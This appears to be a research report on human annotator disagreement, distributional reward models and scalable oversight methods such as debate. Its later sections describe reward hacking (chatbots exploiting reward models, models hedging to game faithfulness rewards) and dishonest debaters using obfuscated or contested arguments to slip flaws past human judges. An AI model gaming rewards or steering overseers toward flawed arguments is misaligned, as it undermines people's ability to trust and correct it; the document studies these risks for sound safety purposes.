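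A model with a separate output for each annotator can give a different answer for each one. Researchers have compared such models with other approaches in a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements. The first, in 2021, used six language and image datasets. The second replaced entailment and similar tasks with subjective ones, such as detecting offensive language, because training on merged labels was "obviously inappropriate" for those, according to *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023).

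The third returned to entailment. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes four datasets, one of which is the first round of VariErr. Competitors could predict the share of annotators who chose each label, the choices of each of the four annotators, or both. The organisers replaced cross-entropy with the absolute difference between predicted and actual shares, partly because cross-entropy has counterintuitive properties. For example, a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.67 on an item with a 60/40 split, but zero on a unanimous item.

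| System | Average error in a label's share | Wrong predictions of an annotator's choices |
|---|---|---|
| twinhter | 12 points | 12% |
| Uncertain (Mis)Takes | 15 points | Did not enter |
| Most common answer every time | 30 points | 35% |
| Random answers | 34 points | 50% |

The two leading systems were statistically tied on predicting shares. twinhter used a BERT-based model that treated each combination of text and annotator as a separate example. It also read annotators' explanations, which often reveal the label, so its score may overstate how well it would do with only the premise and hypothesis. Uncertain (Mis)Takes had a language model generate 128 explanations for each premise-hypothesis pair, grouped them by whether they entailed one another, and used the spread across groups as a sign of ambiguity.

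Across all four datasets, the three best systems first predicted each annotator's labels and then added up the predictions. Examples of an annotator's past labels helped language models more than age or gender did, though demographic information helped some smaller models. The competition didn't test whether these methods work for new annotators, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. A developer whose users never label anything would have no past labels to learn from.

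### Asking a language model how people will split

The gap between models and people widens on contested texts in other labelling tasks, as it did on MultiNLI. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators in several text-labelling studies. In the more reliable studies, average agreement with a human fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. But a model that does badly on ambiguous texts may still be unable to predict which texts are ambiguous.

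*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on that prediction, using 60 combinations of model size, prompt and reasoning method. The tasks covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, but not NLI.

The method of asking for predictions made a large difference. Asking a model what share of people would choose a label usually worked better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. In 95% of matched comparisons, asking for the share was better at tracking which items divided people, but counting answers was usually better for predicting the majority label.

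The effect of reasoning depended on the model's training. Reasoning step by step usually helped ordinary chat models. Ni and colleagues compared these with models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On items where the minority made up a third to a half of annotators, the reasoning models predicted the split better than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Making them reason for longer did not consistently improve their predictions.

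That result doesn't show that reasoning always makes models worse at predicting the human split. On the selected items, a model that always predicted a 50/50 split would be at most 17 points off, so the test favors models that hedge. On a random sample of items, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in 62% of comparisons. Models have also changed a lot since the study. Still, the result gives developers a reason to test separately how well a model predicts disagreement, because getting better at finding the single right answer may not improve that ability.

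### The case for the majority label

Most datasets have only a few labels per item, and a distribution based on five votes is unreliable. If three of five annotators choose entailment, and all shares were equally likely beforehand, the share of the population that would choose it could plausibly be from 22% to 88%. If 60 of 100 annotators choose it, the range is 50% to 69%. Both samples give the same 60/40 target. Gruber and colleagues describe a label that would record this difference as a distribution over the possible shares, but researchers have rarely used it.

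This is a stronger objection to evaluating models on five votes than to training on them. Majority labels are noisy too, and when five votes give the wrong majority, training treats the wrong answer as certain. Errors in the vote shares tend to cancel out over many similar items. In Singh and colleagues' experiment on judging politeness, with fewer than seven labels per item, training on distributions reduced KL divergence from 0.430 to 0.361 and left accuracy unchanged.

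Careless mistakes are a more serious problem, because they don't cancel out. The workers whom Nie and colleagues screened still mislabelled about 8% of the easy pairs. A model that learns their distribution exactly will give clear entailments a probability of only 0.92. A checker that multiplied such probabilities over a faultless 20-sentence summary would put the chance that every sentence is supported at 19%. If the mistakes were independent, a majority of five votes would be wrong on only about 0.5% of the easy pairs. Removing the labels that annotators later withdraw, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, would help but requires a second round of annotation.

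The many uses that need a single decision, such as whether to publish a summary, give little reason to train on majority labels, since a developer can always take the top label from a predicted distribution. In Kohli's experiment, that top label matched the majority at least as often as the majority-trained model's label did. The distribution is more useful when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If wrongly accepting a claim is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the developer should accept a claim only when the probability of support is above 80%.

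Knowing where people disagree doesn't always improve decisions, though. Bisharat and colleagues simulated a system that sends 30% of comments to human moderators. When it sent the comments the model was least confident about, the model was right on 77.0% of the rest. Perfect knowledge of how the annotators had split raised this only to 77.2%. But the simulation counted the majority label as right, so it can't show whether moderators would decide better if they saw the split.

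The 80% rule also assumes that the predicted share is the probability that the claim has support. This is reasonable when the standard is what readers infer, but not when the claim can be checked. If only 40% of annotators notice a wrong digit in a resolution number, a model that learns their distribution will give the claim a 60% probability of support, and a model that learns the majority label will label it supported. Both are wrong, and the developer needs a label from someone who has checked the number.

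## Should a reward model learn a distribution?

How a grader handles disagreement matters more once its output becomes a reward, because training pushes another model towards whatever scores highest. Suppose a model can end a summary with a cautious claim that 95% of readers think the source supports, or with a bolder one that 60% think it supports. A grader that outputs only the majority label labels both as supported and rewards them equally. If the grader outputs the label distribution, and the reward is the natural logarithm of the share of readers who think the claim is supported, the cautious claim gets −0.05 and the bolder one −0.51.

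Training can magnify that difference enormously. The reward that Roit and colleagues used gives the entailment score a weight of 1 − λ and the penalty for drifting from the starting model a weight of λ. The model that maximises it writes each summary with a probability proportional to

P_start × P(entailment)^((1 − λ) / λ)

With λ at 0.1, the exponent is 9. If the starting model wrote the two claims equally often, the fully trained model would write the cautious claim about 63 times as often as the bolder one. With λ at 0.2, the ratio would be about six. Under the majority-label grader, the two claims would stay equally common. Training usually stops before this optimum, so the real shift would be smaller.

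There is a good case for discouraging the bolder claim. If two in five readers of a medical summary think the patient's record doesn't support a statement, the summary is probably better without it. If the grader uses the majority label, any other reward, such as one for lively writing, can also push the model towards claims that barely pass.

But some contested claims are useful inferences. In the earlier example, perhaps 75 of 100 readers would infer that a man cooking a breaded pork chop is frying it. With an exponent of 9, that inference becomes 13 times rarer relative to a claim that everyone accepts. The reward is highest for claims that nobody could dispute, and a model can write those most easily by saying very little.

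Models trained for faithfulness tend to say less. Roit and colleagues inspected 60 summaries whose classifier label flipped during training, nearly always from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had made a detail vaguer, for example by saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Doubling the weight on faithfulness in *MedAgent-R1* made the model hedge and lowered its accuracy from 75.1% to 74.1%. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models avoided errors by giving short, uninformative answers, and neither of two remedies fully solved the problem.

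A yes-or-no reward may do less damage than a graded one. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for factual accuracy. The graded reward was the share of an answer's claims that web pages supported. The yes-or-no reward was 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the answer and the pages, and 0 otherwise. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the graded reward cut the rate of false claims in long answers from 62% to 41%, and the yes-or-no reward cut it to 38%. But the graded reward also lowered the model's score on a test of general helpfulness from 54.7 to 42.2, as its answers drifted towards vague, trivially true statements. With the yes-or-no reward, the score was 53.9, and biographies shrank from 30 claims to 14 but kept nearly all of their nine or so correct ones.

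This is only indirect evidence for majority labels. The graded reward was the share of claims that were supported, not a share of readers, so it could rise when the model added easy claims. The yes-or-no reward was based on a check for contradictions, so a bold claim could still pass if the pages neither supported nor contradicted it. Converting the share of supported claims into a yes-or-no reward, with a cut-off of one half, still made answers less helpful. When the penalty for drift was too weak, the model trained with the yes-or-no reward also resorted to short answers.

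A developer could also combine the two approaches by capping the reward. For example, a claim could receive the maximum reward of zero if at least 80% of readers accept it, and log(share / 0.8) otherwise, where share is the fraction of readers who accept it. The bolder claim would then receive −0.29 and the pork chop inference −0.06. The model would get no extra reward for replacing a claim that at least 80% of readers accept with a trivial one.

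### What pooled comparisons reward

Most reward models for chatbots learn from comparisons between two answers. If 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all 100 choices scores A higher than B by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the data record a single win for A, and widening the gap always lowers the loss on that pair, just as greater confidence lowers the loss of a classifier trained on majority labels. Only early stopping, a penalty on large scores or conflicting evidence from similar pairs will then limit the gap.

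Even a correct lead doesn't guarantee that the trained model will reproduce the split. Training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(lead / β), where β is the weight on the penalty for drift. If A and B start out equally likely, a lead of 0.41 makes A 1.5 times as likely as B when β is 1, which matches the 60/40 vote, but 58 times as likely when β is 0.1. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls this amplification of majority views preference collapse.

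A lead of 0.41 also leaves out how much people care. It could come from 100 people who are nearly indifferent, or from 60 who strongly prefer A and 40 who strongly prefer B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when the reward model's input lacks something that affects people's choices, such as who the annotator is, what standard they applied or what mood they were in. They call this missing information hidden context.

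Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant takes 1 point of benefit from each of 80 well-off users, because it wastes their time, and gives 20 points to each of 20 poorer users. The average benefit of mentioning it is then (20 × 20 − 80 × 1) / 100 = 3.2 points per user. But 80% of comparisons favor the answer that leaves it out, so the reward model scores that answer higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, even though the majority's preference is mild and the minority's need is strong.

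When there are more than two possible answers, pooled comparisons follow a voting rule known as the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
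|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If C had not been an option, A would have come first. So the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer included. A's supporters could also make A win by falsely claiming to like B least, which would lower B's average to 40%.

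The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any answer any score, so real reward models will follow it only roughly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranks answers by their average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. It can mislead when hidden context affects some answers much more than others, as with the grant.

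No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. If the poorer users gained only 2 points each from reading about the grant, they would vote as before, but mentioning it would leave users 0.4 points worse off on average. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to ask people how much the difference matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to intense preferences can be dangerous, because people with the most extreme views would then have the most influence.

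When people judge whether a text supports a claim, the hidden context is more often their knowledge or strictness than their personal stakes. Chemists accept a claim about ferrous sulfate that other readers don't, and some annotators reject any inference that doesn't necessarily follow from the text. If a developer pools comparisons from all of these people, the reward model learns a mix of standards that nobody chose.

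### How often preferences diverge, and why

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement in two datasets of comparisons between chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. The paper counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% and 15% respectively, some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

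They also examined samples of diverging pairs to see what might have divided people. A pair could have several causes:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is longer or more detailed | 38% | 44% |
| The answers use different formatting | 20% | 32% |
| The request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Personal taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
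| An answer contains an error | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes have little to do with entailment. Whether a source supports a claim doesn't depend on headings or bullet points, so the 39% and 24% can't be used to estimate how often people disagree about support. The cause closest to entailment is a request with several readings, which is like an ambiguous premise, though errors matter in both settings too.

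Disagreement about correctness could be a better guide, and it is common in HelpSteer2. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators' scores for the same answer were at least 2 points apart on a 0–4 scale for 42% of correctness ratings and 43% of helpfulness ratings. But an earlier analysis cited by Zhang and colleagues found that people's ratings of correctness and overall quality agree almost perfectly. The correctness ratings may therefore reflect how much people liked an answer, not a separate check of its facts.

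Annotators also split because some judgments are unreliable, not only because tastes differ. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability and warns that simple pooling gives unreliable judgments too much weight. In MultiPref, the average reliability score was 0.65, though most of the very low scores belonged to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much people's ratings varied within a theme in a dataset about harmful content. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually from person to person, with no separate group of careless annotators, so a developer can't solve the problem just by removing a few bad ones.

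The scores from ordinary reward models mostly fail to show when people's preferences diverge. One model that Zhang and colleagues trained on merged HelpSteer2 scores put the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when people agreed on the better one and 1.34 points apart when they were strongly divided. A language model acting as judge did no better on MultiPref, picking a winner in 74% of pairs on which preferences diverged and 73% of pairs on which people agreed.

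### Reward models that predict a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. In the simplest version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the scores of A and B vary independently, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models of this kind using only the winner of each comparison.

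Zhang and colleagues added the strength of each preference. Their model treats a difference in scores of less than 0.5 as a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and above 1.5 as a strong one. Suppose the mean difference is 0.2 in favor of A. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 65% of people will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties, with 26% strongly preferring A and 20% strongly preferring B. Training matches these predictions to the annotators' choices and allows for a correlation between the two scores, since people tend to rate similar answers alike.

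They tested the models on 500 MultiPref pairs. Accuracy is how often the model gave the higher score to the answer an annotator chose. The last column, AUROC, is the chance that the model ranks a random pair that strongly divided annotators as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 |
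| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 |
| Mean and variance, winner only | 0.533 | 0.549 |
| Mean and variance, with strength of preference | 0.664 | 0.615 |

A developer can predict a spread without losing accuracy, but an AUROC of 0.615 is not high. The model ranks the two pairs the wrong way round 38% of the time. If strongly divided pairs were as common in the test as in the full dataset, there were only about 55 of them, so the true AUROC could easily be 0.08 higher or lower. The Bradley-Terry models, for which a small lead was the sign of disagreement, did slightly worse than guessing. Training on all the votes made them less confident overall but didn't help them identify contested pairs. For entailment, by contrast, Kohli's classifier became much better at spotting contested pairs after training on label distributions, although it had 100 votes per pair and MultiPref has only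 four.

Extreme disagreement is particularly hard to predict. Models in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) usually ranked items correctly by how much people disagreed, but their predictions clustered around the middle and were too low for the most contested items. Predicting the full distribution of ratings often worked better than predicting the variance directly.

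*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains another problem with the model that learned only from winners. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. A lead of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 2 predicts that 69% will prefer A, and so does a lead of 2 with a combined standard deviation of 4. So comparisons alone can't determine how large the spread is. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 fix the scale, which may partly explain why their version did better.

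Fang and colleagues fix it with two anchors, a low and a high quality threshold. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the probability that an answer's score exceeds each one. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 16% chance of exceeding the second, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

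Anchors raised accuracy on one benchmark but not on another. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench was 72% for Bradley-Terry, 73% for a mean-and-variance model without anchors and 80% for one with anchors from a DeepSeek model. On the second benchmark, PPE-P, the figures were 59%, 58% and 58%. The gain on RewardBench may not come from modelling disagreement, because the anchored models were also trained on labels from a capable grader, either an external reward model or a language model acting as judge, and the other models weren't. Each answer had only one set of anchor labels, which can't show how much people disagreed about it.

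A simpler finding in the same study may be more useful. Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a chatbot. When the reward came from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to majority labels, the chatbot soon learned to exploit it, and the chatbot's quality, as scored by a stronger reward model, fell. The same happened with the unanchored mean-and-variance model. They don't report this rapid decline when the Bradley-Terry model was fitted to the actual vote shares, a change that requires no new kind of reward model.

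A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent two groups that give an answer opposite scores. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a method borrowed from image generators. A language model first converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. A small network then starts from a random score and refines it in ten steps, guided by those numbers. Repeating this from 32 starting points gives a set of scores whose distribution can take any shape.

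Averaged over several benchmarks, this model scored 66.2, compared with 62.3 for a single-score model and 64.1 for an earlier distributional one that used the same data and underlying language model. Much of its advantage comes from one benchmark. A newer single-score model of similar size reached 76.9 after different training, so a reward model doesn't need to learn a distribution to be highly accurate.

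The shape of the predicted scores carries some information about disagreement, but the scores often split into separate clusters even when people nearly agree. When Wang and colleagues compared them with people's helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, the predicted scores split for 38% of answers whose ratings were at most 1 point apart, 56% of those with ratings at least 2 points apart, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. For correctness, the dimension closest to support, the predicted distribution matched the human ratings better than a fixed distribution on one measure and worse on two others.

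### When several answers are acceptable

People who disagree about which answer is best can still agree that several are good enough. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot answers to questions about local life, such as language at work and religious practice. Three people rated three answers to each of 107 prompts and could accept any number of the answers. Raters accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases, and on 79% of the prompts at least two answers each won a majority. A reward given to only one answer per prompt would discard the others that most raters accepted.

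Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If their ratings had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, about the same as the 79% observed. The 79% therefore shows that people found most of the answers acceptable, but not that the discarded answers represented distinct points of view. People's written reasons are better evidence of that. For example, some accepted an answer because it explained a local proverb as a friendly invitation, not an insult. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so the effect on a chatbot is unknown.

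For support judgments, this is a reason to ask readers about each claim separately. Readers might split 60/40 when choosing between two claims even if 90% of them judge each one supported, and a reward model would then learn to prefer one claim for reasons unrelated to support. Separate labels also avoid the scale problem that Fang and colleagues describe, because the share of readers who accept a claim is itself a meaningful number.

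Halpern and colleagues propose keeping several reward models instead of one that predicts a distribution. They choose the models so that the share scoring A above B matches the share of people who prefer A. For a 60/40 split, three of five equally weighted models would score A higher. On four datasets, groups of two to four models matched people's votes better than any single model that always picks a winner. That is a weak test, because a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict the 60/40 split by scoring A 0.41 higher than B. The advantage of the group is that each model has a consistent set of preferences and can be used to train a separate chatbot. But the models don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, because many different mixtures of opinion produce the same votes.

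A developer with several chatbots can show users a range of answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random for each request. For a contested inference, showing a range could mean telling the reader that the source suggests the claim but doesn't state it. Halpern and colleagues note that a neutral answer or a refusal is sometimes safer than reflecting the disagreement.

### Turning a distribution into a reward

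Most training algorithms need one number per answer, so a developer who has a distribution must still choose how to reduce it to a single number. That choice can matter more than the distribution. Suppose, as before, that 60% of readers accept the bolder claim from the start of this section and 95% accept the cautious one. Readers who accept the bolder claim find it very informative and score it 10, while those who accept the cautious one score it 5. Anyone who rejects a claim scores it 0.

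| Rule | Bolder claim | Cautious claim | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the middle reader | 10 | 5 | Bolder claim |
| Mean | 6.0 | 4.75 | Bolder claim |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 4.0 | 4.3 | Cautious claim |
| 10% quantile | 0 | 5 | Cautious claim |
| 1% quantile | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Mean, but abstain if over 20% reject | No reward | 4.75 | Depends on how training treats abstention |

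Averaging the scores lets a contested claim win if the people who accept it value it enough. This protects useful inferences, but it also means an exciting claim can win despite weak support. A developer who wants only the mean can use a model that predicts only the mean score.

A low quantile is the score that only a small share of readers would go below, so using it gives the most critical readers a veto. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. Using the 1% quantile instead of the mean made the model less likely to prefer harmful answers and barely changed its accuracy on helpfulness. Fang and colleagues also got better results from lower quantiles when they picked the best of several answers, although they measured quality with another reward model.

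A 1% quantile would be a poor choice for support judgments. Even the screened workers in ChaosNLI mislabelled about 8% of easy pairs, so at that quantile nearly all claims, even clear ones, would look rejected. The quantile has to be higher than the rate of careless mistakes. At 10%, the rule accepts a claim only if more than 90% of readers do, which would exclude many reasonable inferences.

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean is a milder version of the same idea. If scores follow a bell curve, the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations is the 34% quantile. Wang and colleagues used this rule to choose among candidate answers, with tiny gains. With 32 candidates, their score on a set of correctness benchmarks rose from 57.6 to 57.8.

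Abstention helped more. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of cases in which their model's prediction of the winner was least certain, its accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 points on the correctness benchmarks and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on another benchmark. A single-score model could get some of this gain by setting aside the pairs with the closest scores. But Zhang and colleagues found that close scores did not help identify the pairs people disagreed about, so a distribution may be better at finding those pairs.

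If the reward is the logarithm of the share of readers who accept a claim, it is never above zero. A developer who records an abstention during training as zero would therefore give contested claims a higher reward than the cautious claim's −0.05, and the model would learn to write claims that divide people. Leaving the answer out of the update is safer. In algorithms that compare several answers to the same prompt, giving that answer the average reward of the others has the same effect. The model then has no incentive to make contested claims more or less often, and a person can decide whether the source supports them.

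## What does disagreement mean for scalable oversight?

Sending contested claims to a person helps only if people can settle them, and scalable oversight depends on the same condition. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. But people can disagree even about small problems, as with the parachute pair, which is two short sentences and split its readers 50 to 50.

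### Where a person decides what follows

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. The person doesn't need to understand the whole question, because the debaters can narrow it down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One system writes the change, and a second looks for flaws and claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first system traces through the function to defend it, and the dispute narrows to a single call to a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the second objects that the documentation covers a different version from the one in use. A person can then decide the debate by looking up the version number.

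A debate about a summary may depend on whether "the ayes have it" supports the claim that a vote was unanimous, which a judge can't settle by looking something up. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a cooperative method that reduces a disagreement to a simpler crux, which a weaker judge then checks. Like debate, this method works best when the crux is a fact. If two systems disagree about whether India is larger than China, the crux is what "larger" means, and a judge can only choose a meaning.

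Task decomposition splits a question into parts small enough for people to answer or check. Someone must also judge whether the conclusion follows from the partial answers, which is another entailment judgment. The dispute over the Company X documents was about this kind of judgment.

In step-by-step supervision, a person or a model trained on people's marks labels each step of a solution right or wrong. For most steps, this means deciding whether the step follows from the earlier ones. A solution can pass this test and still miss the point of the task. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of bisection, which finds a number by repeatedly halving the range it could be in. Each halving may be correct even though the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. When the study used a step checker to find such shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions the checker flagged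 were shortcuts. Judging the solution as a whole isn't straightforward either. On the same 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26% as shortcuts, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

In AI-assisted judging, a person gets a critique of the answer or a list of things to check, but still decides whether the critique reveals a real mistake. If an AI system does all the grading, the human judgments come earlier, in the labels developers use to train and test the grader.

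### How errors add up over a chain

Suppose a conclusion rests on 20 steps, and 95% of people would give the same verdict on each step. If one random person judges each step, the chance that all 20 verdicts match the majority's is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

If five people vote on each step, their majority matches the population's 99.88% of the time, and the chance that it matches on all 20 steps rises to about 98%. But if one of those steps splits the population 55/45, the majority of five matches on that step only 59% of the time, and the chance of matching on all 20 falls to 58%.

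| Steps that split 55/45 | One rater per step | Five raters per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 98% |
| One | 21% | 58% |
| Two | 12% | 34% |

These figures assume that errors are independent, both among the people judging a step and from one step to the next. If the five people at each step always made the same mistakes, they would do no better than one person, and the 98% would fall to 36%. Dependence between steps can instead raise accuracy. If 5% of people misjudged every step and everyone else misjudged none, one person judging the whole chain would get it right 95% of the time. The calculation also counts the majority's verdict as correct, even where most people share a mistake.

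Random errors mostly make this kind of oversight too strict. If a chain fails whenever any step fails, a sound chain with one rater per step fails 64% of the time, while a chain with one bad step that 95% of people would reject passes only 2% of the time. A bad step that many people would accept is more dangerous. If 45% would accept it, a chain containing it passes 40% of the time, even with five raters per step.

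### When the system chooses the argument

An AI system can often argue for a conclusion in several ways, and training rewards the arguments that judges accept. Contested steps may therefore not be a matter of chance, though the discussion so far has treated them that way.

Suppose two flawed arguments reach the same false conclusion. In one, the bad step convinces 5% of people, so a majority of five judges accepts it 0.12% of the time. In the other, the bad step convinces 45% of people, and a majority of five accepts it 41% of the time, about 350 times as often. Even if only 1% of flawed arguments were contested like the second, and the rest were like the first, the contested ones would make up 78% of the flawed arguments that were accepted. Training on those verdicts would make contested arguments more common, even if the system had no intention of deceiving anyone.

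*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI systems that do safety research. Training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The share of contested pairs in a dataset, between one in eight and one in four, is therefore a poor guide to how often contested steps will appear in arguments that a trained system selects.

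Debate offers some protection, because the opposing system can point out the weak step. That helps if judges recognise the weakness once they see it. But Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that presentation style alone moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, whichever side was right. The problem may grow with the gap in ability between judge and system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

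### How theories of debate treat judge error

Splitting a claim into parts can hide a flaw even when every part has a definite answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a huge number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and splits the claim into parts: the number has no factor in the first range, none in the second, and so on. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that some part is false. But finding the false part would require factoring the number, which neither can do. If the honest debater has to name that part, it will usually lose. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

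In prover-estimator debate, the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into parts. The estimator, Bob, gives each part a probability of being true. If there are 20 ranges and the flaw could be in any of them, Bob can give each part a 95% chance of being true. Alice then picks one part to debate further and predicts whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, a person judges the remaining part, and Alice receives

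reward = direction × (verdict − Bob's probability)

The direction is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. If Bob's probability is 0.95 and Alice says it is too high, she gains 0.95 if the person rejects the part and loses 0.05 if the person accepts it. Since she can't locate the flaw either, she can't expect to gain by challenging him. Earlier rounds work similarly, except that they compare Bob's new estimates with his previous ones.

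The proofs treat the human judge as an oracle that gives one fixed answer to each question, so they don't cover contested questions. Suppose instead a random reader gives the verdict, and 55% of readers would say "true". If Bob gives a probability of 0.55, Alice gains nothing on average by challenging it in either direction (0.55 × 0.45 − 0.45 × 0.55 = 0). Debate would then reward Bob for predicting how readers split, whether or not most of them are right.

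Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a condition called stability to handle imprecise judgments. An argument is ρ-stable if errors that affect each part with a probability of at most ε change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε. One of their examples is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds did, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of error, the conclusion is wrong at most 20% of the time.

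A chain of 20 necessary steps has a ρ of 20. With the same 5% chance of error per step, the conclusion could be wrong up to 100% of the time if exactly one step failed each time, or 64% of the time if the errors were independent. So a single contested step can determine whether the conclusion holds, while a single contested study among many barely matters.

An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. Unstable arguments therefore make the protocol less useful but not less safe, because Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice. The current version of the proof, from July 2026, corrects an error in an earlier definition of stability but leaves systematic human error as an open problem.

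*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models people as a function H that returns a distribution over answers to each question, so a 55/45 split fits the model. Asking enough people removes random errors. If people are systematically wrong about a question, an oversight protocol has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

Nobody knows in advance which questions those are, so Irving assumes only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. He then lets Bob overwrite the human answers to up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still works after any such set of changes. When ε is 1%, for example, her argument fails if it depends on a few answers that Bob can overwrite within his 1% limit.

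People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win would ask them almost exclusively questions from that 1%. Here again, the debaters choose contested steps strategically, and Irving says that a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make the method safe.

A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. One reply suggested giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, or raising ε until the method stops being useful and then lowering it a little. The second option would set ε based on practicality rather than safety. Neither option works well for the parachute pair, because readers' own judgments are the standard for a correct answer.

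### Experiments with human judges

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering either specialised exam questions or questions about a long story that they had five minutes to read. With its help they scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had scored unaided. Both tests had answer keys. The results come from four people per test, after the team excluded one person from each group who had outscored the assistant unaided.

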